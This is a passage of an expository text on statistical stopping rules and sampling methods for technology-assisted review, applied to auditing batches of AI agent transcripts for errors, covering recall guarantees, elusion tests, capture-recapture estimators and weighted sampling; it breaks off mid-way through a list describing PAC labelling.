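In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant email out of hundreds of thousands. In medicine, researchers writing a systematic review, which summarises all the studies on a question, screen thousands of titles and abstracts. Both groups use technology-assisted review (TAR) to avoid reading everything.

For reviews in which people read every document before handing it over, Grossman and Cormack recommend a protocol called continuous active learning. The reviewers give the software at least one relevant document, and it scores the others by how likely they are to be relevant. The reviewers read the highest-scoring documents and mark each as relevant or not. The software retrains on those decisions and scores the remaining documents again. This cycle repeats until hardly any of the top-scoring documents are relevant.

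This is a one-phase review. In a two-phase review, people first train the model, which then selects a fixed set of documents for others to read. Lewis and colleagues recommend two phases when some reviewers cost more than others, and one phase when they all cost the same.

In an audit, a faulty transcript corresponds to a relevant document. Recall means the same thing in both settings, and elusion becomes the error rate among unread transcripts. The main difference is that faulty transcripts are usually rarer than relevant documents. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, simulated ranked reading on 81 collections, mostly from systematic reviews, which had on average 3,600 records, 167 of them relevant. They excluded collections in which less than 1 percent of records were relevant, because the results would have depended mostly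 on the ranking model. A batch with 20 faulty transcripts in 2,000 is right at that limit, and 20 examples give a model little to learn from.

Even with more examples to guide the ranking, people had to read at least 49 percent of the records in half of the simulated reviews to find 99 percent of the relevant ones. That is how much they would read if they knew exactly when to stop, and using a stopping rule adds to it.

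### Testing whether enough errors have turned up

According to *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, reviewers who stop early should be able to say how confident they are that they have reached a given recall. To make this possible, Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020) propose in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* that reviewers read in ranked order for a while, then sample randomly from the unread documents and test the hypothesis that recall is still below the target.

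Suppose the ranked reading found A errors and left U outputs unread, and a random sample of n of those contains k more errors. For a recall target T, the smallest number of errors in the unread part, before sampling, that would put recall below the target is

K = ⌊(A + k)/T − A⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If K errors were there, the chance that the sample would contain k or fewer is

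P = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(K, i) × C(U − K, n − i) / C(U, n).

The review can stop when P falls below 5 percent.

Say the auditor has read 500 transcripts in ranked order, found 38 faulty ones and left 1,500 unread. If the auditor has missed two errors, recall is 38/40, exactly the target of 95 percent. If the auditor has missed three, it is 38/41, or 92.7 percent. The auditor must therefore rule out three missed errors. The chance that n random readings miss all three is

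(1500 − n)(1499 − n)(1498 − n) / (1500 × 1499 × 1498),

which first falls below 5 percent at n = 947. The auditor reads 1,447 transcripts in all, which takes 482 hours, and saves 28 percent of the reading. If one of the sampled transcripts is faulty, the auditor needs 1,127 random readings instead of 947.

How many more transcripts must be read depends heavily on how many errors the ranked reading found. The figures in the table are for a case where 1,500 transcripts are unread and the random sample contains no errors.

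| Errors found in ranked reading | Missed errors to rule out | Clean random readings | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1,426 | 475 hours |
| 19 | 2 | 1,165 | 388 hours |
| 38 | 3 | 947 | 316 hours |
| 95 | 6 | 589 | 196 hours |
| 190 | 11 | 357 | 119 hours |

If the ranked reading found fewer than 19 errors, a single missed one would put recall below 95 percent, so the auditor has to read nearly everything to guarantee that level. A recall guarantee therefore takes more reading when the agent is better, whereas the reading needed to show that the error rate is below a fixed tolerance stays the same.

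Callaghan and Müller-Hansen saw this in real collections. One had 47 relevant papers among 5,999. When the reviewers had found 45 of them, 5,029 papers were unread, and ruling out three more relevant papers would have taken 3,176 clean random checks. Another collection had 240 relevant papers among 4,108. When the reviewers reached the target, 3,369 papers were unread, and ruling out 13 missed relevant papers would have taken only about 690 clean checks.

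Even a better test would need most of these checks. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that when an unread pile of U items contains no missed items, any valid audit must check a number of items roughly proportional to U/m to rule out m missed ones. This holds even if the auditor uses the results of earlier checks to choose later ones and knows the truth about everything outside the pile.

### How well the rule works

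Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested the rule on 21 collections from completed reviews, running 100 simulations on each with the recall target and confidence level both set at 95 percent. The rule saved an average of 15 percent of the reading and missed the recall target in 3.3 percent of runs. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row, a common rule of thumb, saved 41 percent but missed the target in 39 percent of runs.

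The 17 percent saving in the paper's summary comes from a variant that draws no random sample. It treats the most recent documents in the ranked order as a random sample, repeats the calculation for every possible starting point and uses the lowest result. This variant missed the target in only 0.95 percent of runs. The idea is that documents near the top of a ranking should be at least as likely to be relevant as those below, so a long run with no relevant documents is even stronger evidence for stopping than a random sample with none.

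That assumption can fail. Repke and colleagues saw reviews in which a new group of relevant records turned up after long stretches with none. Similarly, a model that has learned to recognise failed tests might rank every transcript with a leaked password near the bottom. Only a true random sample protects the auditor against this.

The random version has a smaller flaw. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen recalculate P after each document and acknowledge that they did not formally correct for the repeated tests. The effect is slight in the transcript example. If four errors remain when sampling begins, the auditor could stop too early after 947 readings with no errors or after 1,127 with one, and the total risk of stopping too early is 5.7 percent instead of 5.

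Repke and colleagues compared 15 stopping methods in 223 simulated reviews. The rule, applied to the ranked order as in the variant without a random sample, was the only method that never stopped before reaching its target. It was also slow to stop. With a target of 95 percent, reviewers would have read an average of 34 percent of the records that remained after they reached the target. Müller-Hansen co-wrote both papers, but the result fits the earlier tests. The rule is stricter than it needs to be, since it is allowed to fail 5 percent of the time and never did.

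An extension called Buscar is meant to reduce this wasted effort. Its bias parameter is how many times more likely the ranking is to pick a relevant document than an irrelevant one. A bias of 1 gives the original rule. At higher values, the same run of clean readings counts as stronger evidence, so the review stops sooner. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2023), in *Trustworthy stopping criteria for reliable work savings from machine learning prioritised screening*, report savings close to the theoretical maximum when they could set this parameter accurately.

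The bias is hard to set accurately during a live review. If the auditor overestimates it, the review stops too early, and the errors that would reveal the mistake remain unread. The BuscarPy guide *Calculate stopping criteria* describes safe estimation as work in progress. PIK, the climate research institute in Potsdam that presents the method on its website, warns that nobody has yet validated it for any bias other than 1. An auditor who needs a guarantee should leave the bias at 1 and draw a real random sample.

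### Drawing the random sample first

Lewis and colleagues draw the random sample before the ranked review begins. Reviewers read random documents until they have found a chosen number r of relevant ones, and record which ones these are. Different reviewers, who do not know which documents are in the sample, then start the ranked review from scratch. The review stops when it has reached a set number j of the r relevant documents.

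For 80 percent recall, the simplest version uses a random sample of 14 relevant documents and stops when the ranked review has reached them all. If the review stops before reaching 80 percent of all relevant documents, then all 14 must be among the first 80 percent it reaches. Because the sample is random, the chance of that is at most 0.8^14, or 4.4 percent. The review therefore achieves at least 80 percent recall with 95 percent confidence, regardless of how good the ranking is.

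In general, for a recall target t, j is the smallest number for which

Σ (from i = 0 to j − 1) C(r, i) × t^i × (1 − t)^(r − i) ≥ 0.95.

Lewis and colleagues call this the quantile binomial confidence bound because the stopping point is an upper bound on a quantile. The quantile is the place in the reading order by which reviewers have found a share t of the relevant documents. Reviewers can use any reading order, including one based on keyword searches or tips from colleagues. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule is less flexible because it determines which documents reviewers read once sampling begins.

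Fixing j in advance also avoids the common mistake of calculating recall on the sample after each batch of documents and stopping as soon as it reaches the target. As in any audit with repeated looks, this favours lucky results. With 10 relevant documents in the sample and a target of 80 percent, reviewers would stop on reaching the eighth. On average they would have found only 73 percent of all relevant documents, and they would fall short of 80 percent about two times in three.

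### The cost of finding too much

Lewis and colleagues argue that recall beyond the target, which reviewers tend to regard as a bonus, is a major source of cost because the last relevant documents are usually far apart in the ranking. A larger random sample lets the review stop closer to its target, as the table shows for a target of 80 percent.

| Relevant documents in the sample | Stop on reaching | Share of the sample reached | Upper limit on recall (95% confidence) |
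|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% | 100% |
| 30 | 28 | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 96% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 90% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 86% |

Tests on about 160,000 news stories measured how much review was needed, using nine topics as search targets and 100 random samples of each size. For one topic, the longest review with 14 relevant documents in the sample was 14 times as long as the longest with 30. For another, the longest review based on 14 covered nearly the whole collection because one of the 14 came very late in the ranking. A single mislabelled document in a sample that small could have the same effect.

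The advice to draw a larger sample doesn't apply to the 2,000 transcripts. If 40 are faulty, finding 14 of them at random takes about 680 readings and finding 30 takes about 1,460. The extra readings outnumber those that stopping closer to the target could save. Lewis and colleagues found the same for their rarest topic, where finding each relevant story for the sample meant reading about 410 irrelevant ones, and the smallest sample required the least reading overall. If only 20 transcripts are faulty, finding even 14 takes about 1,330 random readings. For a recall target of 95 percent, the formula would require 59 faulty transcripts in the sample, more than either batch contains.

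### The elusion test

Many legal reviewers use a simpler check. They read in ranked order until relevant documents become rare, then draw a random sample from the documents they plan to discard. They stop if the sample contains few enough relevant documents, or none. This elusion test is a valid way to limit the error rate in the discarded pile if they planned to draw only one sample. Lewis and colleagues point out that reviewers often add a failed sample to the training data, resume the ranked reading and test again later. Repeating the test until it passes makes a pass by luck more likely, as it does in any other audit that draws fresh samples.

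A valid elusion test may still give only a weak lower bound on recall. Suppose two auditors each leave 1,500 transcripts unread, then check 300 of those at random and find no errors. Both can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most 13 faulty transcripts remain, an elusion of at most 0.9 percent. If the first auditor had already found 38 faulty transcripts, recall is at least 38/51, or 75 percent, at the same confidence. If the second had found 5, the lower bound is only 5/18, or 28 percent.

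The number of relevant documents missed also depends on how many documents are left unread. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen compare two reviews in which 2 percent of the unread documents are relevant, and the review with more unread documents has missed more. Grossman and Cormack calculate that finding no relevant documents in a sample of 1,600 limits elusion to 0.23 percent. In a large lawsuit with 500,000 discarded documents, up to 1,150 relevant ones could still be among them.

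They therefore recommend estimating recall from several samples at once. Their standard plan takes 400 documents that the reviewers marked relevant, 400 that they marked irrelevant and 1,600 that the software excluded. An independent reviewer then judges all 2,400 in shuffled order, without knowing which group each came from. Sampling the documents marked irrelevant catches relevant ones that the first reviewers misjudged.

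### Whether recall is worth its price

The auditor who found 38 faulty transcripts needed 947 clean readings to guarantee 95 percent recall. If the company repairs those 38 and only needs a residual error rate below 1 percent, the auditor has to rule out 20 remaining errors instead of three. That takes 208 clean readings from the 1,500, or 69 hours instead of 316, and the number of readings does not depend on how many errors the ranked reading found.

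Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, make a similar argument for medicine. A doctor may only need to know whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough to use, and a few large studies can be enough to answer that. One of their rules stops when the 95 percent confidence interval for the test's accuracy lies entirely on one side of a threshold, such as 75 percent of cases detected. They tried it on 135 questions from published reviews.

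When the question was whether a test detected enough cases, Fletcher and Stevenson's rule gave the same answer as the full evidence 93 percent of the time, although reviewers had found only 42 percent of the relevant studies. For false alarms, it agreed 97 percent of the time at 31 percent recall. A decision can therefore be right at low recall, but an older rule, which stops when new finds become much rarer, did better on the first question. It agreed with the full evidence 98 percent of the time and saved 75 percent of the reading, compared with 74 percent for the new rule. The new rule recalculates an ordinary confidence interval after every study, so it does not keep the 95 percent guarantee.

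A bound on the residual error rate is still not enough for an auditor tracing password leaks, since 19 leaks could remain. Because the batch contains so few errors, the auditor should plan to read nearly all of it, perhaps in ranked order so that the company can start repairs early.

### Checking what a language model has excluded

Researchers increasingly let a language model discard records that no person will read, and several reviews from 2026 include a random check of the discarded ones. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, checked 207 such records and found one wrongly excluded, an elusion rate of 0.5 percent (95 percent interval 0.01 to 2.66 percent). Applied to all the excluded records, this rate suggests about 9 missed papers, but possibly as many as 50. The reviewers had agreed to keep 115 records, so recall at that stage could have been as low as 70 percent despite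 the low elusion rate.

*Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026), a review of research on waste heat in cities, shows how much a small sample can miss. From 2,343 records that a model had rejected, the reviewers drew 90 that it had rejected with high confidence and 60 with medium confidence. They found no relevant papers in either sample, but 9 records had looked promising enough to read in full, so they checked all the other medium-confidence rejections and found 12 papers that belonged in the review. They did not check the remaining high-confidence rejections, where finding no relevant papers in a sample of 90 still allows an error rate of up to 3.3 percent.

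Some studies never check the discarded records. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared two human screenings of 1,131 records with seven runs of language models. The best run found 84 percent of the 316 papers known to be eligible. But the researchers had looked up the full text of a record only if at least one of four chosen screenings, two human and two by models, kept it. The other 209 records were left out of the scoring, so true recall may be lower. A later run kept 13 of the 209, and on a second look the researchers could not rule out two of them.

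They also gave GPT-5.4 the same records and instructions twice. Each run found about 83 percent of the eligible papers, but the runs differed on 94 records, including 29 eligible papers that only one run kept. An elusion test therefore applies only to the list of exclusions from which the auditor drew the sample. The auditor should save that list before sampling, because running the scanner again, even with the same model and prompt, could discard different transcripts.

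## Ranked searches that stop on an estimate of what is left

The random sample in the previous section can take more reading than the search itself. An auditor who had found 38 faulty transcripts in 500 ranked readings needed to read another 947 randomly sampled transcripts, all clean, to guarantee 95 percent recall. Many reviewers skip the sample and judge from the ranked reading whether they have found enough errors. This saves a lot of reading, but every such rule relies on an assumption about the unread outputs that nobody can check without reading some of them.

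### Clean runs and bends in the curve

The simplest rule stops after a fixed number of clean transcripts in a row, such as 50 or 200. It assumes that errors are no more common further down the ranking than in the run just read. Even if that is true, 50 clean transcripts show only that fewer than 5.8 percent of the unread ones are faulty, at 95 percent confidence. With 1,500 unread transcripts, that limit is 87 errors. A run of 200 lowers it to 1.5 percent, or 22 errors. The real confidence is below 95 percent, because the auditor watches for a clean run throughout the search and so has many chances to find one by luck.

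The knee method uses the curve of errors found against outputs read, which usually rises steeply and then flattens. It compares the rate of finds before the bend with the rate after it:

ρ = (errors before the bend / readings before it) ÷ ((errors after the bend + 1) / readings after it).

Under the rule in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, the review stops once people have read at least 1,000 documents and the ratio ρ has reached 156 minus the number of relevant documents found. The required ratio never falls below 6. A related rule, the budget method, always requires a ratio of just 6, but people must also have read at least 10 × N / (relevant documents found) documents. It stops in any case once they have read three quarters of the collection.

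These rules can disagree widely about when to stop. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 transcripts are faulty. In ranked order, 38 of them are spread evenly over the first 300, one is 400th and the last is 900th. The budget method stops after 513 readings and misses one faulty transcript. The knee method requires the ratio ρ to reach 116, but ρ is 30 after 1,000 readings and 72 after all 2,000, so the auditor reads every transcript. Gordon Cormack and Maura Grossman designed both methods for 70 percent recall, and neither has a setting for a different target.

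### Adding up the model's scores

A ranking model often gives each output a probability of being faulty. The Quant rule, from the same paper, uses these to estimate recall:

estimated recall = (sum of probabilities for the read outputs) / (sum for all outputs).

The rule uses the model's probabilities even for outputs that reviewers have read, although they know how many errors they found there. If the model scores everything too high, the numerator and denominator of the estimate are then both too high, and the mistake partly cancels out. Quant stops when the estimate reaches the target, while QuantCI stops when the lower end of an approximate 95 percent interval does.

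Both rules assume that the model is well calibrated, even at scores close to zero. Suppose the probabilities for 500 read transcripts add up to 36. If the scores of the 1,500 unread transcripts average 0.1 percent, they add 1.5 expected errors, and estimated recall is 96 percent. If they average 1 percent, they add 15 expected errors, and estimated recall drops to 71 percent. A model that has seen only a few dozen errors is unlikely to be calibrated that finely. QuantCI does not solve this, because its interval allows for chance variation but not for wrong probabilities.

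In tests on 45 categories of news stories, Quant overestimated the number of remaining documents in easy categories and stopped late, but underestimated it in hard categories and stopped early. In *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024) found that Quant mostly stopped late. With a target of 70 percent, it stopped at an average recall of 98 percent. With a target of 95 percent, QuantCI never stopped before the end in 2,820 simulated reviews.

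### Fitting a curve to the finds

Another method uses only the positions of the errors in the ranking. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, fit a smooth curve to the rate at which relevant documents have been found so far and extend it over the unread documents. The area under the extended curve is the expected number of relevant documents still unread. They treat the actual number as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, and take a high estimate, normally its 95th percentile. The review stops when the relevant documents already found reach the target share of the estimated total.

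The method assumes that the rate keeps falling along the same curve. The table compares two curves for the 2,000 transcripts, both from the family that Stevenson and Bin-Hezam recommend. At position x, one curve is 0.2 × e^(−x/200), which falls exponentially, and the other is 0.5 / (1 + 0.042x), which falls more slowly in the long run.

| Expected errors in readings | 1–100 | 101–200 | 201–300 | 301–400 | 401–500 | 501–2,000 |
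|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential curve | 15.7 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Slower curve | 19.6 | 7.0 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 16.1 |

Both curves predict about 37 finds in the first 500 readings, and with so few errors the auditor could not tell which is right. But one curve implies that about 3 errors remain, while the other implies about 16.

Stevenson and Bin-Hezam fit a curve only after the search has found enough relevant items. The required number starts at 20 and falls steadily to zero as reading continues. A batch with 10 faulty transcripts would therefore need at least 1,000 readings before the rule could stop, and a batch with 2 would need at least 1,800.

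### Sampling more heavily from the top

Li and Kanoulas (2020), in *When to Stop Reviewing in Technology-Assisted Reviews*, combine searching with sampling. Their method, AutoStop, draws documents at random but favours those ranked higher. The chance of drawing the document at rank r is proportional to ln(N/r), where N is the number of documents. In a batch of 2,000 transcripts, the top one is therefore 11 times as likely to come up in each draw as the one at rank 1,000. After each round, AutoStop retrains its model and ranks all the documents again.

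To estimate the total, AutoStop divides each relevant document found by π, its chance of having entered the sample by then:

estimated total = Σ 1/π.

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator estimates the total number of faulty outputs by counting each one found in the sample as 1/π, where π is its probability of being selected. A faulty output with a 10 percent chance of selection counts as ten, because it represents itself and nine similar ones that the sample probably missed. Each faulty output has probability π of being counted, so it contributes 1 to the estimate on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even when the ranking is poor, as long as the selection probabilities are correct.

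Li and Kanoulas prove that the estimate is right on average, but the proof assumes that earlier finds don't affect the probabilities in each round. In practice they do, because the model learns from them. Suppose a faulty transcript has an even chance of selection in the first round. If reviewers find it, the retrained model puts it at the top and is sure to select it again. If they don't, its chance stays even in the second round. The transcript counts as 1 if it is found in the first round and as 1/0.75, or 1.33, if it is found in the second. On average it contributes 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.33 = 0.83 instead of 1, so the estimate is too low.

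The estimates in their experiments were indeed too low for recall targets of 80 and 90 percent, though Li and Kanoulas attribute this to the rarity of relevant documents. They also tested an alternative, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which avoids this bias by weighting each draw by its probability at that moment. But stopping as soon as any fluctuating estimate reaches the target still favours estimates that happen to be low.

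### Errors that two reviewers share

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. An auditor can apply this capture-recapture method to two reviewers who check the same transcripts separately.

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second reviewer has found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60 percent. If that reviewer finds 60 percent of all errors, the 24 finds imply a total of

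30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

Together the reviewers have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 errors, so they have missed an estimated 4.

The calculation assumes that the errors one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find, but real errors differ in difficulty. Suppose the batch actually has 60 errors, 30 easy and 30 hard. The first reviewer finds 24 of the easy ones and 6 of the hard ones, while the second finds 22 and 2. If they work independently within each group, their findings will overlap on an average of 17.6 easy errors and 0.4 hard ones. The counts are again 30, 24 and 18, and the estimate is still 4 missed errors, but the reviewers have missed 24.

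Bron and colleagues use this idea with one human reviewer and five automatic searchers. Four are different ranking models and the fifth picks documents at random. The searchers take turns proposing documents, the person judges each one, and the software records how many searchers have proposed each relevant document. If f₁ relevant documents came from exactly one searcher and f₂ from exactly two, an estimator by the statistician Anne Chao puts the number still missing at

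f₁² / (2 × f₂).

If many relevant documents were found by only one searcher, that suggests many others were found by none. In one example, a collection of 2,481 documents held 120 relevant ones. After 500 judgements, the person had found 92 of them, including 40 found by only one searcher and 33 found by exactly two. The formula gives 40²/(2 × 33), or about 24 missing documents, for an estimated total of 116 with a 95 percent interval of 103 to 145.

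Chao's formula allows for some documents being harder to find than others, but in that case it gives only a lower bound on the total. The four ranking models also use the same word counts, so they could all miss a relevant document with unusual wording, though the random searcher offers some protection against this. The estimate also doesn't account for documents that the person misjudged.

### Agreement among AI screeners

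AI models can also replace the reviewers. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, Chang and Zhang (2026) consider several AI agents that pass items to a person, who judges only the items they pass on. They ask what an operator could learn from the results, even with unlimited data.

The agents can agree and still be wrong. If they all respond to the same features of a transcript, and those features don't settle whether it is faulty, the votes would look the same whether the consensus was right or wrong, and adding agents cannot remove the remaining mistakes.

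Chang and Zhang describe a conference with 1,000 submitted papers. Three AI reviewers nominate 200, and human experts accept 120 of those. Any number of the other 800 could be acceptable, so the reviewers have found between 13 and 100 percent of the acceptable papers. Knowing which reviewers nominated each accepted paper narrows this range. Each reviewer was the only one to nominate 30 of the accepted papers, each pair nominated 6 that the third did not, and all three nominated the remaining 12. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. This implies that there are at least 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 acceptable papers that no reviewer nominated, so recall is at most 120 / 270, or 44 percent.

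This bound assumes that a paper found by one reviewer is at least as likely as other acceptable papers to be found by another. Specialists who cover different topics can violate that assumption, and the bound may then overstate the number of misses. Even when the assumption holds, the bound is of little use for approving a batch, because it can show that the agents have missed many errors but not that they have missed few, which an auditor has to show in order to stop.

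Overlap can still help decide whether to pay for another reviewer. A fourth AI reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 acceptable papers. Chang and Zhang calculate that a random check of 192 of the 800 rejected papers would estimate the number of acceptable papers missed to within 50, with 95 percent confidence. The random check does not need a larger sample when there are more AI reviewers, and it requires no assumption about how they work.

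### How often the rules reach their targets

Stevenson and Bin-Hezam compared several rules on the same rankings. The table shows the results for a target of 90 percent recall in 91 medical reviews and 34 searches of a US governor's emails. The last row shows the rule from the previous section that draws a random sample first and fixes the stopping point in advance. That rule requires more reading than the table shows, because the comparison left out some of the reading done for the sample.

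| Rule | Medical: reached target | Medical: share read | Emails: reached target | Emails: share read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect stopping | 100% | 7% | 100% | 0.5% |
| Fitted curve | 90% | 17% | 100% | 3.5% |
| AutoStop | 49% | 45% | 94% | 77% |
| Random sample first | 92% | 64% | 97% | 12% |

On the medical reviews, the fitted curve did nearly as well as the random sample with about a quarter of the reading. But the rankings used in that test were among the best available. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam also tried the rule on 29 rankings, some of them experimental, that research teams had submitted for the 2017 medical reviews. On average, it reached the target only 35 percent of the time. A power-law curve, which declines more slowly, reached it 84 percent of the time, but people had to read 69 percent of the documents.

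The rule's confidence setting does not fix this. On the good rankings of the 2017 reviews, lowering the setting from 80 to 20 percent reduced the success rate only from 90 to 87 percent. A success rate measured this way is an average over past collections, while a confidence level from a random sample applies to every batch, including one where the ranking fails.

Bron and colleagues ran each rule 30 times on 94 collections from published reviews. They set the target to 95 percent for rules that accept one. The table shows how often recall reached 95 percent.

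| Rule | Share read | Average recall | Reached 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, best estimate | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| Budget method | 35% | 97% | 76% |
| Chao, upper end of interval | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| 200 irrelevant in a row | 41% | 98% | 89% |
| 400 irrelevant in a row | 52% | 99% | 96% |
| AutoStop, upper end of interval | 74% | 98% | 89% |
| Knee method | 82% | 99% | 93% |
| Quant | 82% | 100% | 100% |

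Stopping after 200 irrelevant documents took about as much reading as the cautious version of Chao's estimator and reached 95 percent recall more often. The estimator is at a disadvantage because one of its five searchers picks documents at random. Even with perfect stopping, reaching 95 percent recall would require reading 33 percent of the documents with its combined search, compared with 22 percent with the standard ranking that most other rules used.

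The knee method saved little reading because it stopped before the end in only 34 percent of runs. Bron and colleagues suspect that many collections had too few relevant documents for it, as in the transcript example. In Li and Kanoulas's tests, however, the same rule required people to read only 29 to 42 percent of similar medical collections, so the amount of reading evidently depends on the implementation or the choice of collections.

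None of these tests covers very rare errors well. Bron and colleagues left out collections with fewer than ten relevant documents, but a good batch of 2,000 transcripts may have only two faulty ones.

### Stopping when the answer is clear

Fletcher and Stevenson base stopping on estimates of a medical test's accuracy, not on an estimate of what is left. Their interval rule, described in the previous section, stops the search when the evidence puts that accuracy clearly above or below a threshold. They also tried a simpler rule with no interval, which stops once every running estimate has stayed on one side of the threshold by a margin that shrinks with each study. If the threshold is 75 percent of cases detected, a single study showing more than 81 percent is enough to stop. The simpler rule saved 93 percent of the reading, more than the interval rule did, but it agreed with the full evidence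 less often, 81 percent of the time.

The interval rule scored 80 percent or more on a measure of whether each rule stopped only when the full evidence was conclusive, and no other rule exceeded 73 percent. But the measure favours the interval rule, because evidence counts as "conclusive" when the final interval excludes the threshold, which is nearly the rule's own test.

The method suits medical studies because the software ranks them by topic, not by result. When transcripts are ranked by suspicion, an error rate calculated from the top of the list would be too high for the batch. Ranked reading can still show for certain that the original batch exceeds the 1 percent tolerance, because finding 21 faulty transcripts is enough, whatever the others contain.

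### Using an estimate to time the random sample

An auditor can safely use an estimate to decide the order and amount of work. In the example with 38 errors found and 1,500 transcripts unread, the auditor needed to read 208 random transcripts without finding an error to show that the residual error rate was below 1 percent after repairs. Such a sample will be free of errors 64 percent of the time if 3 errors remain, but only 9 percent of the time if 16 remain, in which case the auditor would do better to continue the ranked search first. A fitted curve or Chao's estimator can help the auditor decide when to switch from searching to sampling. If the estimate is wrong, the auditor wastes some reading, but the guarantee still holds, provided they draw the one planned sample from whatever is then unread and accept its result.

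An estimate may also be enough by itself when missed errors do little harm, such as when a team wants examples of common faults to improve a prompt. The team should first test the rule on old batches from the same agent that people have read in full and that had a similar number of errors. Even if the rule worked on all of them, that would not justify telling a customer, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of the transcripts are still faulty, because the new batch may contain errors that the ranking model misses.

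## Using AI scores to decide what people check

An auditor can use an AI scanner's risk scores to draw the random sample as well as to rank transcripts for a search, giving transcripts with higher scores a higher chance of selection. The guarantee still holds as long as every transcript has a nonzero chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance.

### Weighting checks by their chance of selection

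Suppose a scanner flags 200 of the 2,000 transcripts. The auditor reads a random half of the flagged ones and a random ninth of the other 1,800, for 300 in total. They find 15 faulty transcripts among the flagged ones and 1 among the rest. Dividing 16 by 300 gives an error rate of 5.3 percent, which is far too high because a third of the sample came from the flagged group, which makes up only a tenth of the batch.

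Inverse-probability weighting, the method behind the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, corrects this. A faulty flagged transcript counts as 2 and a faulty unflagged one as 9, so the estimate is

15 × 2 + 1 × 9 = 39

faulty transcripts, or 1.95 percent. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a security survey of add-ons for AI agents, needed a correction of this kind because the researchers had deliberately sampled more of the add-ons that contain scripts. In the sample, 38.7 percent of add-ons had a vulnerability. After weighting, the estimate was 27.3 percent.

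One more faulty transcript in the flagged sample would raise the auditor's estimate by 0.1 percentage points, while one more in the unflagged sample would raise it by 0.45. An error raises the estimate more when the item containing it had a smaller chance of selection. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) tested a tool that removes details such as names and race from documents, and a person reviewed 103 of the 4,879 documents. Each long document had a 0.7 percent chance of selection, so each one reviewed represented 140 documents. With simple weighting, a single mistake in one long document would move the overall error rate by almost 3 percentage points.

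Survey statisticians often use Jerzy Neyman's rule, which divides the checks between groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results. For an error rate p, that standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)). Suppose the auditor expects errors in 15 percent of 200 flagged transcripts and 0.2 percent of 1,800 unflagged ones. The products are 200 × 0.357 = 71 for the flagged group and 1,800 × 0.045 = 80 for the unflagged group. The unflagged group should therefore get slightly more than half of the checks, although its expected error rate is 75 times lower.

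The savings from unequal sampling are moderate. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) compared it with giving every item the same chance of human review. The largest reduction in human reviews was 12.9 percent, when the AI predicted human ratings well in one group and badly in the other.

### The unflagged group sets the bound

The unflagged transcripts matter even more for a bound on the residual error rate. Suppose the auditor reads all 200 flagged transcripts, repairs the 30 faulty ones, and then reads a random sample of the 1,800 others without finding an error. The table shows how many faulty transcripts could remain, at 95 percent confidence.

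| Clean unflagged readings | Total reading time | Most errors that could remain | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 hours | 1,800 | 90% |
| 50 | 83 hours | 103 | 5.2% |
| 100 | 100 hours | 51 | 2.6% |
| 250 | 150 hours | 19 | 0.95% |
| 500 | 233 hours | 9 | 0.45% |

The auditor does the same work on the flagged group in every row, so all of the improvement comes from the unflagged readings. To get below the 1 percent tolerance, the auditor must read 250 unflagged transcripts, compared with 277 from the whole batch under the zero-error rule. Reading the flagged group shortens the random sample only because it leaves 10 percent fewer transcripts to sample from.

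The scanner is useful mainly because it leads the auditor to errors that the company can repair. Suppose 32 transcripts are faulty and the scanner flags 30 of them. A random sample of 277 from the original batch would be free of faulty transcripts less than 1 percent of the time. After the company repairs those 30, only 2 faulty transcripts remain, and a random sample of 250 from the unflagged group would be clean 74 percent of the time. If a bad scanner flagged only 3 of the 32, 29 would remain and the batch would pass about 1 percent of the time. The auditor would have wasted the time spent on the flagged group, but the guarantee would still hold.

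Mohl and colleagues also used scanner flags to choose which transcripts people would grade, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged per benchmark. They wanted to measure how many flaws the scanner catches, and even with this design they struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed cases. Twenty-five checks are far too few to bound missed errors, because even if all 25 unflagged transcripts were clean, up to 11 percent of the unflagged transcripts could still be faulty.

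When outputs arrive one at a time, the auditor can decide at random whether to check each one. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a scheme in which a judge reviews every answer that an AI auditor flags and reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability, so every error the AI auditor misses has some chance of being found.

### Leaving the AI's surest labels unchecked

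*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) uses AI scores to decide which items in a dataset need human labels. Its method, PAC labelling, has five steps.

1. An AI model labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a small random sample.
3. For each possible threshold u, the auditor calculates an upper bound on L(u), the share of the whole dataset that the AI has mislabelled with an uncertainty of u or less.
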